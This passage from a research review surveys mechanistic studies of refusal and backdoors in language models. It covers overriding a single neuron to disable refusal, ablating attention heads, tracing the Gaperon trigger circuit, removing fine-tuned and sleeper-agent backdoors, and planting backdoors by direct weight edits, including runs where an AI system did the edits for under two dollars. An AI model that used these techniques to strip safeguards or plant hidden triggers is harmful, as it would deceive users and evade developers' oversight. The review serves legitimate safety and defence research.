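Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, tested single MLP neurons, which none of those head experiments did. They studied five Qwen3 models and two Llama-3.1 models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In each model they found one neuron, out of hundreds of thousands or millions, whose activation they could override to stop the model from refusing.

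They then tested the override on 100 harmful requests that were not used to choose the neuron. The average success rate was 91.7 percent according to an automated judge that checked for coherent answers without a refusal, and 91.9 percent according to a second judge that checked for unsafe content. Removing the refusal direction at every layer did about equally well, at 93.1 and 91.6 percent. Overriding one neuron therefore controls refusal about as well as removing the direction, and it works across many requests.

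The override also lowered accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 1.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The loss on MMLU reached 18.2 points in Llama-3.1 70B. A gentler version, which adapted to each prompt, reduced the average losses to 0.6 and 0.1 points and still succeeded on about 90 percent of requests, so a drop in capability is not a reliable sign of the override.

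This intervention changed activations while the model was running and left the weights as the developer released them. Someone who controls the software that runs a model could use such an override, but a republisher could not pass it on in the weights alone. Comparing the weights with a reference model would not detect it. Kazemi and colleagues did not test whether a permanent change to the weights would work as well or have side effects as small.

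Rather than ablating the neuron, the experiment overrode its value and could push it far outside its normal range, which is a stronger intervention than silencing it. This is good evidence that the neuron can control refusal, but it doesn't show that the model needs the neuron in order to refuse. In Qwen3-14B, overriding either of two other neurons also worked on the validation prompts, so protecting only the best-known neuron would leave an attacker with alternatives.

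The neuron's activation is normally a good detector of harmful requests, which makes it less likely that an extreme value works through a normally inactive pathway. Kazemi and colleagues tested detection on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random safe one. The neuron in Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.969, close to the 0.975 of Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to classify unsafe content.

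At the chosen threshold, the neuron caught 95 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 83 percent for Llama Guard. However, 15 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmless, compared with 5 percent for Llama Guard. The neurons in the other six models scored above 0.9, except the one in the smallest model, which scored 0.853. A developer could use such a neuron as a monitor that needs very little compute, although anyone able to override the neuron could probably also falsify its reading.

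Four Qwen3 models have a public version from before safety training, and in those versions the same neuron already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Safety training may therefore have connected an existing detector to refusal instead of building a new one.

### How deep the neurons are

The table gives each neuron's layer as a share of the model's total.

| Model | Neuron's layer | Layers in the model | Depth |
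|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 32 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 36 | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36 | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17 | 40 | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13 | 28 | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 64 | 63% |

None of the seven refusal neurons is in the last third of the layers, but Kazemi and colleagues searched only the first two-thirds, so they could not have found one there. The neuron in Qwen3-32B is close to the edge of the range they searched. The result shows that an attacker doesn't need a late neuron, but it leaves open whether a late neuron would also work.

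A smaller experiment in the same paper did involve late neurons. In each of three Qwen3 models, amplifying one neuron made the model bring up suicide in replies to harmless prompts, such as a request for a poem about the ocean. These neurons were 71 to 80 percent of the way through the layers. Perhaps the middle layers determine whether the model refuses, and later layers have more influence over what an answer is about. But the evidence for this is weak, because the experiment covered only three neurons and one topic, with 20 test prompts.

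Late layers may also matter more for other kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals based on the limits of a model's knowledge. Late MLP blocks contributed most visibly to the part of the signal specific to knowledge-based refusals. The paper presents its measurements as a diagnosis of that signal, not a full account of how the model refuses.

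Different sets of neurons can support refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to pick the most relevant 1 percent of neurons in four models. The two selections overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent by chance, yet each was enough to install refusal. Because this result is about adding refusal, it doesn't show which neurons an existing refusal uses. But it makes it unlikely that the neurons Kazemi and colleagues found are the only ones that could support refusal.

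### Two studies of removing heads

Studies disagree most sharply about attention heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, concluded that safety depends on a small subset of them. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, removed what they called safety heads and found that the models still refused. Both studies tested removal on 50 harmful prompts per model, and both included Llama-3 8B.

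| | Huang and colleagues | Srivastava and Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen 7B, Qwen2 7B | Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Number of heads removed | 50 in the main example, up to 200 overall | 5, 10, 15 or 20 |
| Basis for choosing heads | Strength of output along the refusal direction | Attention to the system prompt |
| Choice of heads | Separate for each prompt | The same for every prompt |
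| Typical location | Middle to upper layers | Often early, but spread out in Gemma 2 |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | List of refusal phrases |
| Result | Many more harmful answers | At most one refusal lost per model |

In Huang and colleagues' main example, Llama-3 8B refused a harmful request but answered it after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads, about 5 percent. They report that removing "even a moderate number" of heads substantially increased harmful answers across the 50 prompts.

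The three models Srivastava and Panda tested originally refused 39, 49 and 50 of the 50 prompts. After the removals, Mistral and Llama-3 each refused one fewer prompt, while Gemma refused as many as before. Removing 20 random heads had no effect.

### Why the results differ

The difference can't come entirely from the models, since both studies include Llama-3 8B. The most obvious alternative explanation is the number of heads. If that were the main reason, Srivastava and Panda might have seen refusals weaken between 5 and 20 heads, but the count of lost refusals was the same at every step. A steep change could still begin between 20 and 50 heads. Frank's intervention on 26 heads in Phi-4-mini eliminated 12 of 30 refusals, so intervening on only slightly more than 20 heads can matter in some models if they are the right heads.

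The choice of heads looks more important. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the text. A head can attend to those instructions without contributing much to a refusal. Models can also refuse without them. Kazemi and colleagues supplied no system prompt of their own, but their models refused harmful requests until the override. Huang and colleagues selected heads by a property much closer to the behaviour they wanted to remove. In Llama-3 8B, nine of Srivastava and Panda's top 20 heads were in the first layer, far from the middle and upper layers where Huang and colleagues found theirs.

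Huang and colleagues also chose a new set of heads for each prompt. This makes each removal more effective, but it is weaker evidence that removing a few heads works across prompts, because someone who permanently alters a model has to use the same set for all of them. But in Llama-2, a few heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked among the top heads for all 50 prompts, so a fixed set might work nearly as well. Huang and colleagues took this concentration as a reason to train models to spread refusal over more heads.

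Srivastava and Panda favour a different explanation, that the rest of the model compensates for the missing heads. In support, they cite an attack that left the heads in place but added tokens to the prompt to draw attention away from the system prompt. It succeeded on 36 percent of 200 harmful requests with Mistral, 30 percent with Llama-3 and 1 percent with Gemma. The study used about 18 hours of GPU time and cost less than $35.

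The contrast doesn't establish that other components compensated for the heads that Srivastava and Panda removed. The attack targeted whole layers and changed the input to the entire model, so its success might have little to do with those heads. Srivastava and Panda also didn't measure whether other components contributed more after the removal.

When Frank removed the gate head, several later heads contributed less to refusal, not more, yet Phi-4-mini still refused every prompt. The model seems to have more refusal signal than it needs, rather than backups that switch on when needed. True backups may also exist. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found "hydra" features for refusal, which stay dormant until something suppresses earlier features.

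Differences in how the studies identified refusals could explain a little of the gap. Matching against a list of refusal phrases counts an answer as a refusal even if the answer opens with an apology and then complies, so Kazemi and colleagues avoided such lists. Srivastava and Panda acknowledge that their method may count too many refusals, but it would have to miss a great many harmful answers to explain a result this flat.

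The gap probably comes mostly from which heads were removed and partly from how many, while the role of compensation is uncertain. Neither study tested this directly, which would mean removing 20 and then 50 heads from Llama-3 8B under both rankings, with the same prompts and the same judge.

Even if Huang and colleagues are right, their result involves dozens of heads, and removing many more soon damages the model. In Qwen, replies claiming not to understand the request rose from none after 50 removals to 4 percent after 100 and 36 percent after 150. At around 200, the models' outputs became incoherent or very short. Deleting heads is therefore a clumsier way to remove refusal than overriding one neuron or changing one direction. An attacker can control refusal without finding everything that produces it, so the failure to find a small necessary set offers little reassurance.

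### Late in the text or late in the layers

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a refusal more time to fail. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked this with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates how likely the model is to refuse from its internal state at one token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off at about the same level as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

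Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, which they call refusal-suppression heads. These heads reduce refusal, while most others support it or have little effect on it. Removing the strongest refusal-suppression heads, with a cut-off of 3 percent, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. Without intervention, two of the poorly aligned models gave harmful answers to 31 and 32 percent of prompts on JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

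In this case, ablating the heads made the models safer, so the heads are a bottleneck for failing to refuse. Yin and colleagues warn that removing heads could harm other abilities, that models can partly recover after a removal, and that removing too many heads can make text generation collapse. They focused on heads and left MLP neurons largely unexamined.

"Late" can refer to a token's position in the text or a layer's position in the model, which are separate because every token passes through every layer. The drop in refusal comes late in the text, at the end of the reasoning. The heads behind it are also in the model's deeper layers, where the drop is largest, though "deeper" doesn't necessarily mean the last third.

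The refusal neurons that Kazemi and colleagues found respond most consistently late in the prompt, at the tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer, but most of them are in the middle layers. An attacker or auditor who looked only at the final layers would miss most of them, even at the right tokens.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined models with their reasoning switched off, whose prompt format contains an empty space where the reasoning would go. Some attention heads attended strongly to that space when a request was harmful. Removing these heads lowered a probe's estimate of refusal more than removing random heads did. The most influential heads were in the lower layers, but the experiment measured the models' internal state, not their answers.

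Kazemi and colleagues also switched off the reasoning mode of their Qwen3 models, so their result doesn't show whether one neuron could still control refusal after a long chain of reasoning. At that point, attention heads in deeper layers can affect the outcome just before the answer begins.

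## Where does a planted trigger act inside a backdoored model?

A trained backdoor can act at several depths. In Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor, early attention heads detect the trigger, the signal passes through the middle layers at one token position, and the MLP in the final layer turns it into output. This last step is clearly late, but no one has narrowed it down from the whole MLP block to a few neurons. Other trained backdoors vary widely in how many components they depend on and how much damage removing them does.

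### A backdoor that switches languages

Gaperon is a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two triggers, each a short Latin phrase, during pretraining, the initial training on general text. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. Kulumba and colleagues studied the French trigger in the 8B model, where it works on 98.9 percent of prompts. Their results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, probably because the model had seen little German.

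A language switch is convenient to study because it is harmless and easy to measure. Kulumba and colleagues measured it as the average logit of a set of French words minus the average for a set of English words. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

Their clean run used an English prompt followed by the trigger. In the corrupt run, they replaced the vectors of the trigger's tokens with random noise, so the model returned to English. They then restored one part of the model at a time to its state in the clean run and measured how much of the triggered behavior came back.

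To test whether the model was responding to the trigger itself or just to Latin-looking tokens, they put the trigger's nine tokens in random order. French then led in only 12 percent of prompts, compared with 98 percent for the real trigger, and none of the heads they tested had a noticeable effect. Rearranging whole words mattered much less. Four of the five other word orders still worked on at least 96 percent of prompts, and complete reversal worked on 70 percent. A filter that looked only for the exact phrase would therefore miss several variants that work.

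### Early heads assemble the trigger

A model chooses its next word at the last token position, so it must first gather information about the whole trigger there. Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at that position, one layer at a time. Recovery rose gradually between layers 3 and 7 of 32, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5.

They then tested each of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6. No single head recovered more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 percent, so those ten explain only part of how the model detects the trigger. Some of the rest may come from heads that have an effect only in combination.

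The exact starting point is uncertain. Random noise made the model produce garbled text in six of ten test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words instead. Restoring the stream at layer 3 then recovered 47 percent of the effect, up from 1 percent with noise, probably because the noise had left the next few layers with unusable input from the other trigger tokens. From layer 7 onwards, recovery under the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

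### A signal that language probes miss

Between roughly layers 8 and 30, the signal stays at the last position and the model does little more with it. No MLP block in this range made a positive contribution. Attention in layer 17 recovered 22 percent on average, but this varied a lot between prompts, and preliminary removal experiments did not confirm that the trigger depends on that attention.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly throughout the model. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French stayed near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then rose close to 1 at the final layer. A defender who checked only the middle layers for signs of French would have found none.

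The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this is weak, because that direction was stable only in layers 0 to 5, so there was no reliable direction to compare the signal with where the probes failed. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes learned to identify the language of the text so far rather than the language coming next, because they learned from text that was already in French, and a triggered prompt contains no French yet.

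Other probes have done better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes to detect the backdoor state of a "sleeper agent", a backdoored model, even though the probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The Gaperon result is therefore a reason for caution about probes that look for the expected output, but doesn't show that probes fail in general.

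### The final MLP and the last token

Restoring the output of the final layer's MLP recovered 62 percent of the effect, about three times as much as any other single attention or MLP block. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to reverse-engineer backdoored models, also found that MLPs were the most important part.

This is good evidence that a trained backdoor can rely on a late step, but it doesn't identify a decision bottleneck. The block contains thousands of neurons, and Kulumba and colleagues did not test them separately. The block's high recovery may also be partly due to earlier steps, as with the late neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

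Kulumba and colleagues call the last token position a "serial bottleneck." In a triggered run, they replaced the residual stream at that position with its corrupt version, one layer at a time. The noise version eliminated the French signal at every layer, and the version with ordinary English words removed about 95 percent of it at the three layers they tested. Corrupting the other eight trigger tokens in the last few layers did almost nothing, so the model apparently doesn't retrieve a second copy of the signal from them.

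However, this bottleneck is a position in the text, not a small set of components. The model computes the next word from the 4,096-number vector at that position, whether or not a trigger is present. Overwriting the vector stops the backdoor but also destroys other information the model needs. Kulumba and colleagues saw nonsensical output in some cases but did not measure the damage systematically.

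### Heads that normally set the output language

The trigger seems to reuse parts of the model that already control its output language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads in all three Gaperon models, once for their role in the trigger and once for their role in language. They found trigger heads by comparing the real trigger with fake Latin phrases of the same length, and language heads by comparing prompts in another language with English prompts, with no trigger in either. In both cases they patched in each head's average output and measured how much more likely a continuation in the target language became.

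Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model and language. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The models also used many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so these heads aren't just a by-product of the backdoor.

Lasnier and colleagues agree with Kulumba and colleagues that the trigger signal forms within the first quarter of the layers. But in the 8B model, most of the attention heads that stood out are in the last third. One exception is a head in layer 17 that responds to both triggers. It may explain why Kulumba and colleagues saw an effect in that layer, though they found no comparable effect from attention in later layers. The two studies used different controls and measures of success, so it is hard to tell how much the late heads contribute.

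This overlap makes the backdoor hard to remove. When Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared German heads, all three models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. Removing the shared French heads had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models, even after the trigger, so it did not stop the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have other ways to process French because they saw so much of it in training.

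### Detecting the trigger and controlling it

A more precise edit might separate the backdoor from the abilities it relies on. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such an edit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope each will correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic, a language or a trigger.

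At layer 15 of the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues found near-perfect trigger detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Only the residual-stream features gave useful control. In the best run, removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 percent. Amplifying a feature made 89 percent of ordinary English prompts continue in French. One attention feature identified the trigger perfectly, but amplifying it did almost nothing. Removing the features selected alongside it did not reduce the share of French.

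Those numbers are the best from a search over many autoencoders trained on text with extra copies of the trigger. When the training text contained the trigger at roughly its natural frequency, removing features at layer 15 lowered the share of French by at most 38 percentage points. German was harder to induce than French. Amplifying features produced almost no German continuations, although removing them could reduce German continuations from 92 percent to zero.

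Layer 15 is in the middle of the model. At the final layer, removing the selected features did not reduce the share of French, which rose slightly from 71 to 77 percent. Antoun and colleagues think these late features reflect a choice the model has already made. That fits with the large effect of the final MLP, since they examined the stream after the MLP had written its output. They did not look for features inside that MLP, so a few of its neurons might still control the switch.

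The method also works much less well for someone who doesn't know the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders without examples of it, they still found features that switched more than 90 percent of ordinary prompts to French or German. These appear to be general language controls, and finding one wouldn't reveal that a hidden phrase also operates it. It is also unclear whether removing features is harmless, because Antoun and colleagues scored only the language of the output, not the model's ordinary French or its other abilities.

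### Removing a fine-tuned backdoor

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning can be much easier to separate from the rest of the model. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in each of two 8B models: one made the model refuse ordinary requests, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it misclassify text. They then searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would stop the backdoor without changing normal answers. They counted single channels in the attention layers as neurons, along with MLP neurons. The table shows attack success on a dataset other than the one used to plant each backdoor, and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

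| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Refusal | 0.42% | 100% | 0.4% | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 96.1% | 5.5% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Misclassification | 0.14% | 100% | 30.1% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal | 0.18% | 99.6% | 5.5% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 89.5% | 6.3% | −1.5 |
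| Qwen3-8B | Misclassification | 0.08% | 100% | 6.6% | −0.9 |

In models this size, less than half a percent of neurons is still hundreds or thousands of them. But the small side effects of removing them are strong evidence that a backdoor can be separable from normal abilities. The search method may explain part of the contrast with Gaperon. Yu and colleagues searched for neurons that they could remove without much harm, whereas Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the output and then checked what removing them did.

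How the backdoor is trained also matters. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted sleeper-agent backdoors in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. They counted part of an adapter as a complete backdoor circuit only if removing it stopped the backdoor and keeping only that part of the adapter preserved it.

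In ordinary adapters, the circuit typically included 41 to 97 percent of the adapter's units, depending on the model and layers. In sparse adapters, which are designed to use only a few units at a time, it included 3 to 68 percent for the same two models. Stopping the backdoor required far fewer units than the full circuit, at most 7 percent of the units in sparse adapters and 21 to 39 percent in ordinary ones.

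Removing the full circuit from ordinary adapters spread over nine layers also removed about 70 percent of the instruction-following the models had learned in the same training. With sparse adapters over the same layers, removing the circuit left nearly all of it intact. Developers who fine-tune on data they don't trust could therefore use sparse adapters as a precaution, but an attacker has no reason to use them.

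In the same experiments, some of the adapters changed only one late layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, and the trigger still worked at least 94 percent of the time. The location of a fine-tuned backdoor therefore depends partly on which layers the training is allowed to change. Both removal methods require examples of the trigger, which a defender usually wouldn't have.

### A backdoor in reasoning without words

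Some experimental models reason by feeding an internal vector back into the model several times before they answer, instead of writing out their reasoning as text. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) planted backdoors by retraining such models, which had 124 million to 3 billion parameters. On the tasks used for training, the trigger turned at least 99 percent of previously correct answers into the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original, and each run on the larger models took about two to four GPU-hours.

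The backdoor survived 25 rounds of clean fine-tuning at standard learning rates. None of the five defences Parekh tested on the smallest model stopped it without a large loss of accuracy. But a probe trained on labelled examples separated triggered from normal runs perfectly, and comparing the model's input vectors with a trusted copy could also expose the backdoor.

In the smallest model, which has 144 attention heads, removing any one head lowered attack success by at most 3 percentage points. Removing the ten most important heads lowered attack success from 100 to 63 percent, but normal accuracy also fell, from 99 to 70 percent. Pruning neurons also reduced both.

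Parekh contrasts the 3-point maximum with a 90 percent effect from a single head in backdoors that work through ordinary text, citing *Backdoor Attribution*, a 2025 paper by Yu and others. This contrast is probably overstated, because Masiak and colleagues describe the same paper as removing about 3 percent of heads to get a reduction of that size, and only in the best case.

Parekh places the hijack in the upper third of the model. Clean and triggered runs pointed towards nearly the same answers through the first half of the 12 layers, and diverged at layer 8 on one task and layer 10 on another. But the five heads whose removal weakened the backdoor most are in layers 5 and 6. The wrong answer seems to become visible in the late layers, after earlier heads have helped to produce it.

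On one task, each reasoning vector still favoured the correct answer when read separately, even though the model always gave the wrong one. Parekh concludes that the backdoor depends on how the vectors relate to one another. This dependence would make the backdoor harder to remove by editing a single direction, and Parekh's attempt to do so had no effect.

### How typical is a language switch?

Many backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase probably follow the same broad sequence as the one in Gaperon. The model has to combine the trigger's tokens before it can act on them, and it has to change its logits before it can produce the attacker's output. In Gaperon, many heads combine the tokens early on, and the change to the logits is concentrated in one late block.

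The concentration of these steps is much less likely to generalize. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examined several triggers and found that removing single attention heads in the most sensitive layers reduced attack success by 38 to 60 percent. No single head in Gaperon or in Parekh's smallest model had nearly as large an effect.

A language switch is also an unusually simple behaviour to plant. Gaperon already writes fluent French, so the trigger only has to redirect an existing ability. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make it more likely to continue in French. A backdoor that inserts a flaw halfway through a computer program can't rely on earlier output in this way, and may need to keep its signal active for much longer.

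Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or form new ones. A backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests might only need to interrupt refusal, which other experiments have done by overriding one neuron. Removing a backdoor is likely to cause more damage if it reuses existing circuits, whereas a defender who knows the trigger may be able to remove new circuits cleanly, as Yu and colleagues did.

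None of these trained backdoors required a pre-existing late bottleneck, because training could adapt an existing pathway for the trigger or create a new one. The final layers matter more to an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, since that attacker has to choose where to put it.

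## Do the last layers make it cheaper to plant a backdoor by editing weights?

Editing the final layer is a cheap way to plant a backdoor that flips a label or writes a short fixed text. In one study, an AI system planting backdoors usually edited that layer, and a run took about 17 minutes and cost less than two dollars on average. But no one has shown that the same backdoor would cost more to plant in an earlier layer. The final layer's advantage seems to come from being next to the readout, so an attacker can use it without finding a decision bottleneck.

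### BadEdit on newer models

Knowledge editing methods change single facts in a model, such as who leads a country, by altering a few of its weight matrices. In 2024, BadEdit adapted these methods to plant backdoors, using edits that link a trigger to an output the attacker chooses. The backdoors worked nearly every time on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on three newer models, editing two MLP layers in the first half of each. The edit was meant to make the model give one particular label whenever the trigger appeared. The two tasks were classifying sentiment as positive or negative and sorting news into four topics.

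| Model | Task | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | Sentiment | 20.7% | 61.7% | about 50% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | News topic | 0% | 28.7% | about 25% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Sentiment | 1.7% | 49.9% | about 50% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | News topic | 40.0% | 32.3% | about 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sentiment | 10.9% | 81.9% | about 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | News topic | 0% | 51.5% | about 25% |

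Li and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that newer models have more layers, which gradually dilute a change made in only two of them. This would fit Oskin's finding that early changes keep only about a tenth of their direction by the readout. But the number of layers can't be the full explanation. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, more than any of the three newer models. The highest success rate also came from Llama-3.2 3B, which has about twice as many layers after the edit as the 1B model.

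Some of these results are weak evidence about dilution, because the models could barely do the tasks. In three of the six tests, the edited model did little or no better than guessing. The success rate counts only inputs that the model classified correctly without the trigger, so the 40 percent may come from a small number of cases. The Qwen3-4B result is more informative, because the model got 82 percent of the sentiment examples right. The attack's success rate there was only 11 percent, so BadEdit does seem to have become weaker.

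BadEdit may also work better on some weights than others. When Li and colleagues first trained the models with a defensive method called Vaccine, attack success on the 1B model's sentiment task rose from 21 to 40 percent. They suspect that the training changed numerical properties of the weights that BadEdit relies on. If so, a poor result on a newer model doesn't necessarily mean that later layers weakened the edit.

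### Four studies from November 2026

Newer methods work much better, at least under some conditions. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system, DeepSeek Flash, a written description of a backdoor and several hundred labelled reviews. DeepSeek Flash had to alter a small model so that it classified positive reviews as negative when the trigger was present, but not when only one of four close variants of the trigger was present. It could run tests on the model but could not train it, and it received no hint about which layer to edit.

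Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave their AI editors less help. For the language model they tested, which sorted news articles by topic, each editor received the weights, the vocabulary and a written instruction, but had no examples to work from and could not run the model.

The other two studies targeted specific output text instead of a label. In an attack they call Lazarus, Zeng and colleagues rewrote dormant neurons in the final layer so that models working as agents would issue a short command after the trigger. Tanveer tried to make 18 checkpoints produce a short marker text by changing a small share of their weights.

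| Study | Models | Weights changed | Attack success | Side effects | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three, with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters | Roughly 0.5 to 1.4% in 17 runs, 0.0005% in one | 99.2% on average | Under 2 points on average on each benchmark | $1.74 and 16.5 minutes per run |
| Wang and colleagues | One language model, with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.02 to 0.11% | 100% for one of five AI editors | Accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.7 points | No cost for the edits |
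| Zeng and colleagues | Three, with 8 to 31 billion parameters | Six or seven MLP neurons | 98.8 to 99.7% on the 8B model, 51.0 to 83.7% on the 27B model | Up to 6.7 points on benchmarks for the 27B model | A few hundred training steps on the edited neurons |
| Tanveer | 18, with 124 million to 31 billion parameters | About 0.0002% in Phi-2 | Exact text from 8 of 18 checkpoints | Almost none in Phi-2, severe in Phi-4-mini | 54 seconds to 53 minutes for the seven timed successes |

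The success figures measure different things. Liu et al. and Wang et al. measured the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label. Tanveer counted a checkpoint as a success if the exact text appeared in one generated output, so 8 of 18 is a share of models and doesn't measure how reliably each backdoor works.

Zeng and colleagues mostly tested the backdoor on recorded agent sessions, where they supplied the earlier tokens of the planted command and checked whether the model predicted the next one. This is easier than writing the whole command unaided. On the 8B model, the backdoor still worked about 99 percent of the time when the model generated text freely. They did not report the same check for the larger models.

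### Why success varied

The weaker results on Qwen3.6-27B don't necessarily mean that larger models are harder to backdoor, because Zeng and colleagues tested it with more kinds of agent software than the 8B model, including one absent from the data used to fit the edit. Success also rose with more data, from 51 percent with 23 example sessions to 84 percent with about 2,400.

Agent software accepts commands in a particular format, so the planted text has to match it exactly. In a separate test on the 27B model, Zeng and colleagues made one edit intended to make the model issue the same command in several formats. It succeeded in 75 percent of cases for one of the two original agent programs, 26 percent for the other, and 40 percent for a program whose format was not in the training data.

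Many of Tanveer's failed attempts also depended on the settings. Two more checkpoints produced the exact text after larger edits, and Gemma 2 2B did so with three of four triggers. Gemma 4 31B failed in Tanveer's study, but Zeng and colleagues backdoored the same model with at least 98 percent success on the validation data they used to choose settings. Tanveer therefore warns against taking a failed attempt as evidence that a model is immune.

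Longer texts were harder to plant. Tanveer tried both the short marker and a longer, structured request in ten checkpoints, and only three produced the request exactly. Planting the marker in Qwen3-8B took 53 minutes, while planting the request took nearly three hours.

### Side effects and misfires

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by only 0.07 points, and perplexity rose by only 0.4 percent. Scores on school math problems fell by 1.7 points under strict marking, but about half of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

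Making the backdoor precise took more work than making it fire. The AI editor's first attempts flipped 67 to 90 percent of triggered positive reviews, depending on the model, but they increased errors on the worst of the close variants by 25 to 55 percentage points. After testing and revising, usually over several versions, the editor reduced that increase to about 4 points. The increase was larger on unfamiliar text, averaging 10 points when Liu and colleagues took edits developed on short business reviews and tested them on longer movie reviews.

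In Zeng and colleagues' study, the planted command never appeared without the trigger in the main tests. The edited 27B model completed 37 of 88 agent tasks, compared with 41 before the edit. It had only one attempt at each task, so chance could explain much of that difference.

In Tanveer's results, one general method did very different amounts of damage to two models. The edited Phi-2 made the same top prediction as the original at every position tested in eight reference prompts, though eight prompts can't rule out changes elsewhere. Editing Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity on the same kind of test from 33 to 10,894, so anyone using that model would notice something was wrong.

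### Did choosing the final layer make the difference?

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that late layers are attractive places to edit. Their AI editor chose the final layer in 17 of 18 runs, across models with 16, 24 and 36 layers. The exception, an edit halfway through Qwen3.5-0.8B, changed one weight matrix by 7.6 percent of its overall size, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 percent for the five final-layer edits to the same model.

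The mid-layer edit also lowered that model's math accuracy the most, by 6.3 points, or 32 of 512 questions. The worst final-layer edit to the model lowered it by 3.7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that final-layer edits are much cleaner.

That conclusion is plausible, but a single run only weakly supports it. The mid-layer backdoor worked on 99 percent of triggered reviews. On the reviews used for editing, close variants of the trigger set it off slightly less often than they set off the two comparable final-layer backdoors. Two final-layer edits in Llama-3.2 1B were also large, changing a matrix by about 8.6 percent, and one of them raised perplexity by 3.9 percent, the largest increase in the study.

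The editor's choice of the final layer isn't an independent measurement either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek Flash may have learned about model editing from its training data. In two of the runs, the model examined only one depth before choosing the final layer. The task also suited a late edit unusually well, because the backdoor only had to change one next token from "Positive" to "Negative".

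Two of the studies can also be roughly compared because both used versions of Llama-3.2 1B for sentiment classification. BadEdit changed layers in the first half of the model and succeeded 21 percent of the time. The AI editor changed the final layer and averaged 97 percent on movie reviews and 100 percent on business reviews. But the studies differed in more than depth. The AI editor could test and revise its work, and it started from a version of the model that already classified more than 90 percent of reviews correctly.

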